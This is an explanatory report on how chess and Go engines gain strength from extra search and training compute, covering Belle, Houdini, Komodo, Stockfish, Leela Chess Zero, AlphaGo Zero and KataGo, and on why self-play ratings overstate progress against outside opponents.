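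### Belle

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran matches between versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Chess programmers measure this depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. In his first experiment, each version from three to eight plies played 20 games against the version searching one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. In a second experiment, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other.

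The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a chess program's speed adds 100 rating points. Each extra ply multiplied the number of positions by about 5.5, or nearly two and a half doublings, so his rule predicted a gain of about 250 points per ply. Thompson's results matched this between four and six plies. Deeper searches gained less than predicted, starting at a rating of about 2,000.

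The evidence for the bend was thin. With twenty games per match, each of the gaps above has a margin of error of nearly 200 points (margins here are ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time), so a single match wasn't enough to distinguish a gain of 240 from one of 170. Thompson left any major conclusions to the reader. In a 2005 interview he remembered the curve as leveling off, but said he had been working on its steep part and couldn't tell where it began to flatten. Newborn's own 1997 chart of ratings against search depth was almost a straight line up to a rating of about 2,500.

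### Houdini and Komodo

Later experimenters could play thousands of games per match. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a post on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess, Kai Laskos gave the engine Houdini 3 a fixed number of positions, or nodes, to search per move and repeatedly doubled that number. The first five matches had about 5,000 games each, which reduced the margin of error to about 10 points.

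In October 2016 Andreas Strangmüller posted a similar ladder for the engine Komodo 9.3, titled *Doubling of time control*. He doubled the time for the whole game, starting from 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Each match had 3,000 games, with each side playing White once in each of 1,500 openings, so the error margins are at most about 14 points.

| Houdini 3, nodes per move | Elo gained | Komodo 9.3, seconds per game | Elo gained |
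|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 10 to 20 | 144 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 20 to 40 | 133 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 40 to 80 | 112 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 80 to 160 | 101 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 160 to 320 | 93 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 320 to 640 | 73 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 640 to 1,280 | 59 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 1,280 to 2,560 | 51 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | | |
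| 1 to 2 million | 93 | | |
| 2 to 4 million | 79 | | |

(The two ladders start at different amounts of compute, so entries in the same row are not equivalent.)

Houdini's slope falls from about 1,000 to about 260 Elo per tenfold increase in search, and Komodo's falls from about 480 to about 170. Neither curve has a long straight stretch, but a researcher who tested only two or three neighbouring steps could easily have mistaken either one for a straight line.

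Komodo's gains shrank even though each doubling still deepened its search by about the same amount. Strangmüller, who posts as fastgm, also recorded the average depth in each match. Komodo's depth rose from 15 plies to 30, with each doubling adding between 1.85 and 2.02 plies. Each extra ply was worth about 73 points at the start of that range and about 27 at the end.

Belle, by comparison, needed nearly two and a half doublings for a single ply. Modern engines skip most moves, so each doubling adds much more depth. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, another TalkChess discussion, the chess programmer Ed Schröder uses this to explain why a doubling was still worth about 70 points even though engines had become some 1,000 points stronger. Twenty years earlier, each extra ply had multiplied the work by three or four, but by the time of the discussion the factor was only one and a half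 to two.

In the same discussion, Komodo developer Larry Kaufman compared the public ratings of the engine's 32-bit and 64-bit builds, which were identical except that the 64-bit build ran almost twice as fast. The faster build led by about 90 points in fast games and by 71 at a time limit ten times longer, where its lead was between 62 and 82 for all seven Komodo versions he checked. These ratings came from games against many other engines, so the shrinking gain is not limited to programs playing themselves.

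Laskos already had a rule of thumb based on his own matches, and he adjusted it to fit Kaufman's figures better. For one modern processor core it became:

Elo gained from a doubling ≈ 100 · t^(−0.15)

where t is the thinking time per move in seconds before the doubling. The rule gives 67 points at 15 seconds a move and 46 at three minutes. Strangmüller's later ladder bends faster. At 0.2 seconds a move he measured 144 points where the rule gives 127, and at 25 seconds he measured 51 where it gives 62.

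Weaker engines can keep gaining for longer. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a TalkChess contributor reports that the engine Gaviota's gain fell at first but stayed near 125 Elo points per doubling once it searched more than about 28,000 nodes. Komodo's gain had already fallen to 81 points at two seconds a move.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, shows the same pattern. According to *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, an older version playing with 480 seconds per game was 218 points stronger, give or take 16, than the same version with 60 seconds, or about 73 points for each of the three doublings. Running eight processors in parallel for 60 seconds added 179 points, a little less than the extra time did.

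Stockfish 8 gained much less in a 2021 test, only 14 points when its time doubled from 45 to 90 seconds. But the match had only 100 games. Even if 80 of them were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so the result is consistent with no gain or with a gain of more than 40.

The wiki also compares versions 7 to 15 in fast games of about five seconds, with and without 20% more time. The extra time added 32 to 43 points for versions 7 to 11, depending on the version and the openings, and about 25 points for version 15. Stockfish improved by more than 200 points between versions 7 and 11, yet its gain from extra time did not shrink. Most of the drop in that gain came from version 12 onwards, after the developers replaced the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network.

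### A ladder without a plateau

An amateur experiment from July 2026 appears to contradict these results. In *Efficient Thinking*, Louay Alsakka (2026) trained a small, 3.45-million-parameter network on chess positions evaluated by Stockfish, then kept the network fixed and varied the number of simulations, or passes, in a Monte Carlo tree search. His ratings come from games against Stockfish at several reduced strengths.

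| Simulations per move | Rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2,448 | not given |
| 800 | 2,734 | ±76 |
| 1,600 | 2,780 | ±82 |
| 3,200 | 2,839 | ±76 |
| 6,400 | 2,903 | ±82 |
| 12,800 | 2,967 | ±115 |

Alsakka describes this as about 55 points per doubling with no sign of a plateau, but the margins of error are larger than the gain at any single step. If the errors at 800 and 12,800 simulations are independent, the total rise of 233 points has a margin of about 140, so the average doubling could be worth from 25 to 90 points. The results would also fit a curve that flattens as much as Komodo's. In an earlier set of games against different opponents, Alsakka's program rose from 2,411 at 100 simulations to 2,749 at 800, or about 113 points per doubling, which suggests that the curve had already begun to flatten by 800.

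Nobody has reviewed the paper, and its ratings hold only within this experiment. Stockfish had only 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per move, so it played below its nominal strength. The first person to reply on TalkChess asked whether a language model had written the paper. Alsakka answered that he had done the experiments himself and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, heavily for the writing.

The most useful part of the paper may be its account of two effects that turned out to be rating noise. In the first case, Alsakka changed the search to look at all moves briefly and then concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. The new search ran 4.8 times faster, and ratings with a margin of 89 points showed no clear loss of strength. But when he played the two searches against each other for thousands of games with matched openings, the new one was about 200 points weaker with the same number of simulations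 and no better with the same amount of time.

In the second case he made small random changes to a network, kept the best of 16 variants and repeated the process. The winner seemed to have gained 47 points and passed a 120-game confirmation match, but in a cleaner 400-game match it was 24 to 41 points weaker than the original network. Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to pick the luckiest, so the apparent gain came partly from the selection.

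### Why more search adds fewer points

Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that the gain from doubling a top engine's speed has dropped from about 70 points to almost zero, but gives no measurements. In a reply, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington points out that a longer search helps only if it changes the engine's choice of move, and that opportunities for such a change become rarer as the search goes on.

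This explains why each extra second is worth less, but it does not fully explain why each doubling is. An engine searches to one depth, then searches again one ply deeper, and can change its chosen move after every round. Each doubling gave Komodo about two more plies, and therefore about two more rounds. For the gain per doubling to fall, later rounds must either change the move less often or improve it by less when they do.

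A better move also has to affect the result of the game. Every position in Hex is won for one side or the other, but many chess positions are draws with good play, so a player can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw. As both sides get stronger, their remaining mistakes are more often too small to lose the game. In Laskos's matches, draws rose from 16% of games on the first step to 33% on the fifth. The Chess Programming Wiki reports a similar trend in CCRL, a public rating list for chess engines, where draws make up 31.0% of games with 4 minutes for 40 moves and 37.2% with 40 minutes.

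Draws also compress rating differences, as in AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. That is a convincing victory, but its score of 58.5% converts to a lead of only 60 points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390. H G Muller, also in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, adds that quite different results can produce the same rating. A player who wins 9.9% of games and loses 0.1% scores about 55%, and so does a player who wins 10.9% and loses 1.1%, even though the second player's opponent wins 11 times as often as the first's.

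Draws alone cannot explain the Houdini curve, at least at its lower end. The engine with more search won 11 games for every one it lost on the first step, and fewer than 6 on the fifth. The rating gap still falls from about 415 points to about 305 when only those decisive games are counted. This is a smaller fall than in the ordinary ratings (303 to 179), particularly as a proportion, but it shows that the extra search became less valuable.

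### Unbalanced openings

Muller's remedy was to start games close to the boundary between a win and a draw. From an even position, two strong engines will usually draw whatever their difference in skill. If one side starts with an advantage that is almost enough to win, a small difference in skill can decide the game. The engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, so neither benefits overall. Don Dailey, Komodo's original developer, saw a practical difficulty because he wanted to avoid starting positions that were already won or lost, and for most positions nobody can tell whether they are.

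Stockfish's developers now use large collections of unbalanced openings for this purpose. Results on the *Useful data* page show how much the choice of openings matters. Stockfish 17, from 2024, played Stockfish 14, from 2021, which had one, four, six or eight times as much time. Each match had more than 70,000 games, so the error margins are only a point or two.

The wiki also gives a measure based on pairs of games, which reduces the effect of draws:

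100 · log₁₀ [(2a + b) / (2c + d)]

Here a is the number of pairs that an engine won 2–0, b the number it won 1½–½, c the number it lost 0–2, and d the number it lost ½–1½. Tied pairs are not counted. The next table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained on average from each doubling of time, between equal time and eight times as much. Points on the pair measure are not Elo points, so they should be compared only with each other.

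| Stockfish 17's time per game | Openings | Elo per doubling | Pair measure per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | balanced | 41 | 64 |
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 60 seconds | balanced | 21 | 52 |
| 60 seconds | unbalanced | 39 | 57 |

When both engines had six times as much time, the Elo gain per doubling fell by nearly half from balanced openings and by about a third from unbalanced ones. The pair measure fell by only 15% to 19%, with nearly the same results for both sets of openings. Draws therefore caused most of the drop in Elo gain from balanced openings. The tests stop at 480 seconds per game for one older version, so they don't show whether the pair measure also flattens with much longer searches.

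The rating scale can also understate the difference between versions. When the two engines had 60 seconds each and started from balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 13,475 game pairs and lost 131, but its rating lead was only 72 points. Similarly, according to its release note, Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 Elo over the previous version by winning nearly twice as many pairs as it lost.

Draws have not always had this effect. In tests with 40,000 games each, Stockfish 8 led Stockfish 7 by 96 points at 10 seconds per game and by 100 points at 60 seconds, and Stockfish 9's lead over Stockfish 8 rose from 58 to 69. For newer versions, longer games tend to bring ratings closer together. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, from January 2026, 395 points above Stockfish 11 at the index's shortest time control and 225 points above at its longest.

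### How close engines are to perfect play

Stockfish's developers report that top engines of similar strength now draw almost all their games from balanced openings, especially with more time and powerful hardware. Checkers programs started drawing almost all their games earlier. Dailey cites a match between Cake and Kingsrow, two of the strongest checkers programs, that ended with 3 wins, 1 loss and 620 draws.

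A draw rate near 100% could mean that both engines play perfectly, if chess is a draw as most experts believe, or that neither can exploit the other's mistakes. Copies of the same engine are especially likely to overlook the same things. Stockfish 14 had room to improve. With 60 seconds per game and balanced openings, it lost 38% of its pairs against Stockfish 17. Every lost pair contains at least one lost game, and losing from a drawn opening requires a mistake. With eight times as much time, it lost 6% of its pairs, although its ordinary rating rose by only 64 points.

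Blass's claim that a doubling brings almost nothing may therefore be roughly right for Elo from balanced openings with long thinking times, but the engine may still be improving. Even if a doubling brought no gain at all, that would not prove that the engine plays perfectly. Blass describes an artificial game in which working out who has won takes 24 hours of computation. An engine given two hours would play no better than one given a single hour, though both would be far from perfect, because neither could work out who had won.

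Several people have tried to estimate how highly a perfect player would be rated. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies cheating in chess, and his colleagues judge players by their moves instead of their results. An engine evaluates each position, and the researchers average how much worse the player's moves were than the engine's choices. A rough version of the method starts at 3,550 and subtracts points in proportion to this average error, so a player with no errors would be rated 3,550. It ignores how difficult the positions were and can easily be wrong by 100 to 200 points. It also treats the engine's choices as perfect, so 3,550 is strictly an estimate for a player who always agrees with the engine.

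Other estimates extrapolate from the ladders. Laskos fitted the trend in Houdini's results, including its rising share of draws, and estimated that a perfect engine would be rated 4,877 on the CCRL scale. A TalkChess contributor fitted an S-shaped curve to Strangmüller's results for Komodo. The curve levels off 863 points above the weakest version in the test, or about 3,360 on the CCRL scale, and predicts gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points for the next four doublings. In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos instead guessed that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, Komodo would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from a doubling. His rule of thumb is that each doubling adds about 90% as much as the one before. This also implies a limit, though he doesn't mention one, because the gains after one second per move add up to roughly 1,000 points.

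The estimates on the CCRL scale differ by about 1,500 points, even though they come from the same kind of data. Much of the disagreement is about what levels off, because a curve fitted to one engine gives that engine's limit under the test conditions, and a better engine can exceed it. In the wiki's fast games, Stockfish 15 was 555 to 661 points stronger than Stockfish 7 with the same time, depending on the openings.

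Playing strength in chess must have a ceiling, but none of these ladders has been shown to reach it. At the long time controls where top engines now play, draws from balanced openings cause most of the measured flattening. At short time controls, Houdini's gains fell even with draws excluded, and at node counts where it was far weaker than today's best engines. This decline comes from the engine's own search and appears well before perfect play. However, the Houdini and Komodo ladders measure it in matches between copies of the same program, which can exaggerate how much the extra search is worth against other opponents.

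## Leela Chess Zero and the gap between self-play ratings and outside ratings

Training curves can exaggerate progress, just as matches between copies of a program can, because the most convenient opponent for a new network is its immediate predecessor. The best evidence of this in chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that set out to repeat AlphaZero's training.

### AlphaZero's curve and the project that followed it

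Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero's chess network for 700,000 steps and rated it along the way in games at one second per move. The curve climbs steeply from random play and passes Stockfish after 300,000 steps, or about four hours. It is nearly flat for the remaining 400,000 steps. The chart alone can't show whether the game, the network or the training method limited further improvement. The network may have been too small, as the Connect Four experiments suggested.

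Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018. He adapted it from Leela Zero, a similar project for Go. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, volunteers' computers download the latest network, have it play against itself, and upload the games to a server, which regularly produces a new network.

Leela's first public results were poor. In April 2018 it entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and won one of 28 games, when its opponent crashed after three moves. But in season 14 it reached the final match, the Superfinal, and lost to Stockfish by only 50.5 to 49.5. In season 15, which ended in May 2019, it beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5.

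### Two ratings for the same networks

The project's training site rated each new network in games against earlier ones and added the gain to the earlier rating. As a check, a volunteer called AlwaysHasIt kept a second list, *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, which estimated how the same networks would score on the CCRL list. Most networks played 150 games, with a time limit of one minute, against the conventional engines closest to them in strength. AlwaysHasIt puts the error between any two networks at about 20 points.

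These are some of the networks from one training run, Test 40:

| Network | Self-play rating | Estimated CCRL rating |
|---|---|---|
| 41400 | 3,024 | 3,433 |
| 41700 | 3,103 | 3,463 |
| 42000 | 3,154 | 3,487 |
| 42300 | 3,200 | 3,466 |
| 42500 | 3,247 | 3,480 |
| 42700 | 3,275 | 3,492 |

The two scales have different zero points, so only the changes are comparable. From the first network to the last, the self-play rating rises by 251 points and the CCRL estimate by 59.

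Any single network can have a lucky or unlucky result, so averages are more reliable. Between the ten earliest and the ten latest Test 40 networks on the list, the average self-play rating rises by 168 points and the average outside rating by 37, or 22% as much. The outside gain disappears late in the run. The last ten networks average 49 points higher in self-play than the ten before them, but about one point lower on the CCRL estimate.

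The exact ratio is uncertain because these figures come from one tester, who converted his results to the CCRL scale with a fitted curve. Draws also compress the ratings against other engines, but they are unlikely to explain a difference this large, because closely related networks draw many of their games too.

### How the inflation builds up

If the current network misjudges a certain kind of endgame, and its self-play games contain many such endgames, a new network trained on those games learns to steer towards these endgames and win. This raises the new network's rating in a match against the current one, just as better play in general would. Other engines may handle these endgames well, and the gain wouldn't carry over to matches against them.

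The third network then learns to exploit the second network's weaknesses, which differ partly from the first's. It may even forget how to exploit the first network, since it no longer plays against it. The training site still adds both gains to the rating. After hundreds of networks, the total includes many small gains that each helped against only one opponent.

Measurement errors can also add to the total. Purely random errors partly cancel out over a long chain. But if a project keeps only the networks that seem to have improved, luck adds to the total, as it did when Alsakka selected among noisy variants.

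In a made-up example, fifty networks in a row each gain 20 rating points over their predecessor, which requires scoring only 52.9% against it. Of those 20 points, 6 come from playing better against any opponent, 12 from exploiting the predecessor's particular weaknesses, and 2 from luck in choosing which networks to keep.

self-play gain: 50 × 20 = 1,000 points

gain against outsiders: 50 × 6 = 300 points

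The last network scores 85% against an outside engine as strong as the first network, whereas the self-play ratings imply a score of 99.7%.

If a constant fraction of self-play gains carries over to games against other engines, a straight-line trend in outside ratings is also straight in self-play ratings, but too steep. In this example, the slope would be more than three times too high. If the fraction shrinks during training, as it seems to have done in Test 40, self-play ratings can keep rising after progress against other engines has stopped.

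ELF v0, an outside Go program that never changed, received two ratings 882 points apart after playing different versions of Leela Zero. A gap that large normally means that the higher-rated player would win more than 99% of games. As players discuss in the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, the site calculated ELF v0's rating from that of whichever Leela Zero version it had played. In another thread, *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a player asks how Leela Zero could be rated 15,000 when AlphaGo Zero had stopped at about 5,000. The reply is that only AlphaGo's ratings were tied to those of other published programs.

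### Conventional engines and better tests

Developers of conventional engines also measure progress against their own previous versions. Stockfish 16, for example, gained up to 50 Elo over Stockfish 15, according to its release notes. Chess programmers generally expect such gains to be smaller against other engines. Two versions of an engine evaluate most positions alike, so a single improvement can decide many games between them, but the positions where it matters may never arise against an unrelated engine.

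The gain doesn't always shrink against other engines. In games against many of them, Komodo's faster 64-bit build outperformed the slower build by an amount within the range that Komodo gained per doubling against itself, though the time limits and hardware differed.

Testers can limit rating inflation by using a mix of opponents, which makes it harder to gain points from one engine's weakness. They can also keep some opponents unchanged for years as anchors, which stops the scale from drifting. ELF v0 served as an anchor once people treated its strength as fixed, and Neumann and Gros used weakened versions of a perfect solver. Varying the openings stops a program from winning repeatedly with the same line, and AlwaysHasIt used a book of openings up to ten plies long.

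Even with these precautions, a single rating may describe an engine poorly. A TalkChess thread, *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, compares how often engines lost to stronger and weaker opponents in a tournament. Against seven opponents, from strongest to weakest, Houdini lost 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 games, as its rating would suggest. Leela lost 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 2. Seven losses are too few to prove much, but TCEC season 16 showed a similar pattern. Leela was the only engine in the top division that didn't lose a game, yet it finished third because it beat the weaker engines less often than its rivals did. Its outside rating therefore depends partly on how many weak engines the test includes.

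### New networks after a plateau

Leela continued to improve after Test 40 levelled off, at first through larger networks. AlphaZero's network had 27.6 million parameters, while T78, the project's strongest network of the same general type, had 195 million. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that, without search, T30, a network with AlphaZero's architecture, did about as well as AlphaZero on difficult chess puzzles, and that later networks did much better. Some of the improvement came from further reinforcement learning rather than new designs, since T80 solved considerably more of the hardest puzzles than T2, which had the same architecture.

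The next step was a change of architecture. In AlphaZero's convolutional network, each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, so information needs at least seven steps to cross the board from corner to corner. In a transformer, the design behind modern language models, every square can draw on every other square in one step. The project then adapted the design to chess, for example by letting the network weaken the links between distant squares when pawns block the position. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives these ratings for play without search:

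| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78, convolutional | Dec 2021 | 195 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1, transformer | Aug 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2, transformer | Mar 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3, transformer | Oct 2023 | 106 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4, transformer | Feb 2024 | 191 | 7.6 | +270 |

All four transformers used less compute per position than T78. Someone who had extrapolated from convolutional networks alone would have missed this improvement.

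The way the project trained its later networks also suggests what caused the plateau. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter transformer trained on self-play games from an earlier run, using only games played after that run had levelled off. A 100-million-parameter network had played those games, searching 600 nodes per move. The new network became stronger than the old one, so the old network had levelled off below the strength that a network could reach by training on its games. The plateau was also far below the strongest possible play.

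Much of the transformer's advantage disappears once the engine searches. Without search, Monroe and colleagues rate the transformer 278 points above a convolutional network of about the same size. In the full engine, the lead was 112 points at the shortest of three time limits and 105 at the longest, which gave the engine four times as much time. The lead probably shrinks because search corrects many of the mistakes that the weaker network would make on its own. Training and search could also partly substitute for each other in Hex.

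The full-engine matches were also played between two versions of Leela, and they used unbalanced openings, which tend to enlarge rating differences. The lead against other engines may be smaller. For comparison, the paper reports that Stockfish gained about 46 points from version 16 to 17, measured in a similar way.

TCEC matches against Stockfish provide an outside test of Leela's strength, though Stockfish was improving at the same time. In the Superfinal of season 23, in 2022, Leela won two pairs of games and lost 19. In each of the next two seasons it won five pairs and lost nine. In Elo terms, its deficit shrank from about 60 points to about 14, but it was back to roughly 50 and 60 points in seasons 26 and 27. Each match had only 100 games, so the margin of error may be as much as 40 points. Leela did beat Stockfish in the final of TCEC Cup 11 and finished first in two of TCEC's Swiss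 tournaments. Leela improved, but it never gained a lead over Stockfish close to its lead over its own older networks.

### Playing without search, against humans and bots

A program's rating can depend on its opponents even when none of them are related to it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict how Stockfish 16 would score each legal move, using positions from 10 million human games. The program plays the move with the highest predicted score and doesn't look ahead. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

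The researchers suggest three reasons for the gap of nearly 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on, which matters because the network sometimes plays aimlessly when it is winning. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Finally, most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable. Another result in the paper supports this last reason. If ratings against humans and ratings against bots were on the same scale, the network's rating against humans would make it 182 points stronger than the version of Stockfish it learned from, which was rated 2,713 against bots.

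The gain from search also varied with the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues tested a Leela network with no search and with 400 search passes per move. Search added 566 points in a tournament among the programs in their study, but only 396 against Lichess bots. Stockfish gained about as much against bots (227 points) as in the tournament (224) when it spent its time on one search of the whole position instead of searching each legal move separately.

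The gain from larger networks depended less on the choice of opponents. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) estimates that the 270-million-parameter program uses 30 times as much compute per move as a 9-million-parameter version. The larger program was 274 points stronger in the tournament and 245 points stronger against bots, or about 185 and 165 points per tenfold increase in compute.

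Anchoring a scale to one program's rating still leaves some uncertainty. Monroe and Chalmers give AlphaZero's network a rating of 1,620 without search, a figure they took from Ruoss and colleagues' paper before its October 2024 revision. The revised paper rates the same network 157 points higher, at 1,777, although both versions fix the 270-million-parameter program at 2,299.

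## Go programs from AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

In Go, draws do not compress the ratings as they do in chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every grid point they occupy or surround. The second player usually gets 7.5 extra points, called komi, and the half point prevents a draw. Go also has one of the longest training records of any game, because the open-source program KataGo has been training, with interruptions, since 2019.

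### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, learned partly from human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play, as AlphaZero later did. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two training runs, both starting from random play. The first lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games with a network of 20 blocks, each a small group of layers. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 in a match. The second run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games with a network of 40 blocks.

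The researchers rated the program from the 40-day run in a tournament at five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which predicts a score of 87%. It won 89 of 100 games against Master in a match with much longer thinking times. The researchers included AlphaGo's matches against Lee and the European champion Fan Hui to tie the scale to human ratings. They write that without those games, self-play bias would have made the ratings unrealistically high.

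The World Economic Forum (2017) gives the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of more than 4,000, and Ke Jie, then the best human player, about 3,700. The 40-day version was therefore less than 1,200 points stronger than the three-day version. It trained on six times as many games, with a network that took about twice as much compute to run. That is roughly twelve times the compute, so the rating rose by at most about 1,100 points per tenfold increase in compute.

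Within the 40 days, the ratings rose steeply at first and were nearly flat towards the end. They may have flattened because the network was too small, as Neumann and Gros suggested. The learning rate, which sets how much each training update changes the network, may also have contributed. DeepMind cut it a hundredfold over the first 600,000 updates and kept it constant for the remaining 2.5 million. A cut often brings a quick gain in strength, so some of the early gains probably came from these cuts and could not be repeated later in the run.

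AlphaGo Zero also improved on its predecessors through better network design. Silver and colleagues measured this effect separately by training four networks on the same two million games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older network type with a residual network, which has shortcuts that let information skip layers, added over 600 points. Using one network to predict both the best move and the winner, instead of two, added about another 600. Together the two changes added about as much strength as the twelvefold increase in compute.

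### The same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

Several groups then repeated the work with open-source programs. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics cards for about two weeks, or about 74 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics card running for a year). Leela Zero, the volunteer project that led to Leela Chess Zero, took more than a year to reach a similar level.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo won three 400-game matches against ELF by 69, 81 and 96 Elo points, with margins of error of about 36 points. It used about a fiftieth of ELF's GPU time and, by a rough count, about a fiftieth of its self-play computation. By the same count, KataGo needed about a tenth of Leela Zero's compute.

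To find out which changes mattered, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one change removed each time and estimated how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without it.

| Change | How it works | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score predictions | The network also predicts who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | Some layers summarise the whole board and pass the summary to every point | 1.60 |
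| Go-specific inputs | The network receives facts such as which stones are open to certain forced captures | 1.55 |
| Varying the search | A quarter of moves get a long search, the rest a short one | 1.37 |
| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move | 1.30 |
| Forced exploration | The search gives unlikely moves a minimum number of tries, then leaves most of these out of the training data | 1.25 |

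Predicting ownership helps because a game of Go has hundreds of moves but only one result. If the network loses because it misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, but the final ownership of each point does. Varying the length of the search also helps with the shortage of results. Games finish sooner with short searches, which produces more results, but the network learns which moves to choose only from the long searches.

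The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9 is too low, because several of the changes were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to hardware and programming. The four changes that don't depend on Go account for a factor of about 3.6, but they may help more or less in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* notes that finishing more Go games may require a different division of compute than searching more chess positions.

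The Hex experiments did not settle whether a better training method shifts the whole line towards lower compute or makes it steeper. Wu's experience suggests a shift. In *Strength as error distribution*, a forum thread from April 2020, he writes that KataGo and Leela Zero gained similar amounts from each doubling of self-play compute. For KataGo, the gain was very roughly 300 Elo points. At that rate, a program that needs one-fiftieth of the compute to reach a given strength would be about 1,700 points stronger at equal compute.

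KataGo's efficiency advantage over Leela Zero shrank as KataGo got stronger. On the Jane Street blog, Wu estimated that KataGo's first run had learned almost 100 times as fast as Leela Zero in some early stages, but only about 5 times as fast by the time it reached strong professional level. Part of the early difference came from bugs that slowed the start of Leela Zero's training.

### Where KataGo slowed and what raised it again

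KataGo's history page describes three official runs. The first, in February 2019, lasted a week and reached a barely superhuman level at best. The second, in May and June, lasted 19 days and passed ELF. The third trained for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020, and passed the second within two weeks. According to the page, the third run finished more than 700 points ahead of the second, but the ratings listed there for their final networks differ by about 1,010.

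These are some of the ratings from the 157-day run, with 1,200 visits per move. The zero point is arbitrary.

| Days of self-play | Blocks in the network | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 10 | −280 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 512 |
| 15.5 | 20 | 959 |
| 38.5 | 20 | 1,293 |
| 64.5 | 30 | 1,524 |
| 117 | 40 | 1,687 |
| 145.5 | 40 | 1,690 |
| 150 | 40, learning rate cut | 1,788 |
| 157 | 40, learning rate cut again | 1,919 |

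The project added GPUs as the run went on, so compute grew faster than elapsed time. Between day 1.75 and day 15.5, total GPU time grew about ninefold and the rating rose by 1,239 points. Between day 15.5 and day 117, total GPU time grew about elevenfold and the rating rose by 728 points. The gain per tenfold increase in GPU time therefore fell from about 1,300 points to about 700, even though the networks kept getting larger.

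The rating curve flattened after day 117. Over the next four weeks, the best network gained three points while the developers experimented with data from outside the run. They then cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.5 and later by another factor of 2, and the rating rose by 229 points in less than two weeks. They are sure that the cuts caused most of this gain. The plateau came from the learning rate, and the network could already have learned more from games much like those it had been training on.

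Volunteers have continued KataGo's training in a public run since November 2020. By autumn 2026, they had contributed over 106 million training games, and the project had uploaded 958 networks. KataGo's training site records several changes to the network design. Self-play moved to a 60-block network in January 2022. A year later, a network with a new type of block was about as strong as the 60-block one and was expected to run faster. A larger version followed in May 2024. It was about as slow as the 60-block network, but informal tests suggested that it was stronger than the smaller version even with equal thinking time.

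In March 2026 a contributor released a strong network of this larger type, trained mostly on the project's existing games with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters). Much of its strength therefore came from learning better from old data. The project released its first transformers in July and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Self-play switched to them only in late August, so they gained this lead before training on any games of their own in the public run. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' strength. Leela Chess Zero's later networks had similarly become stronger by training on games from a run that had levelled off.

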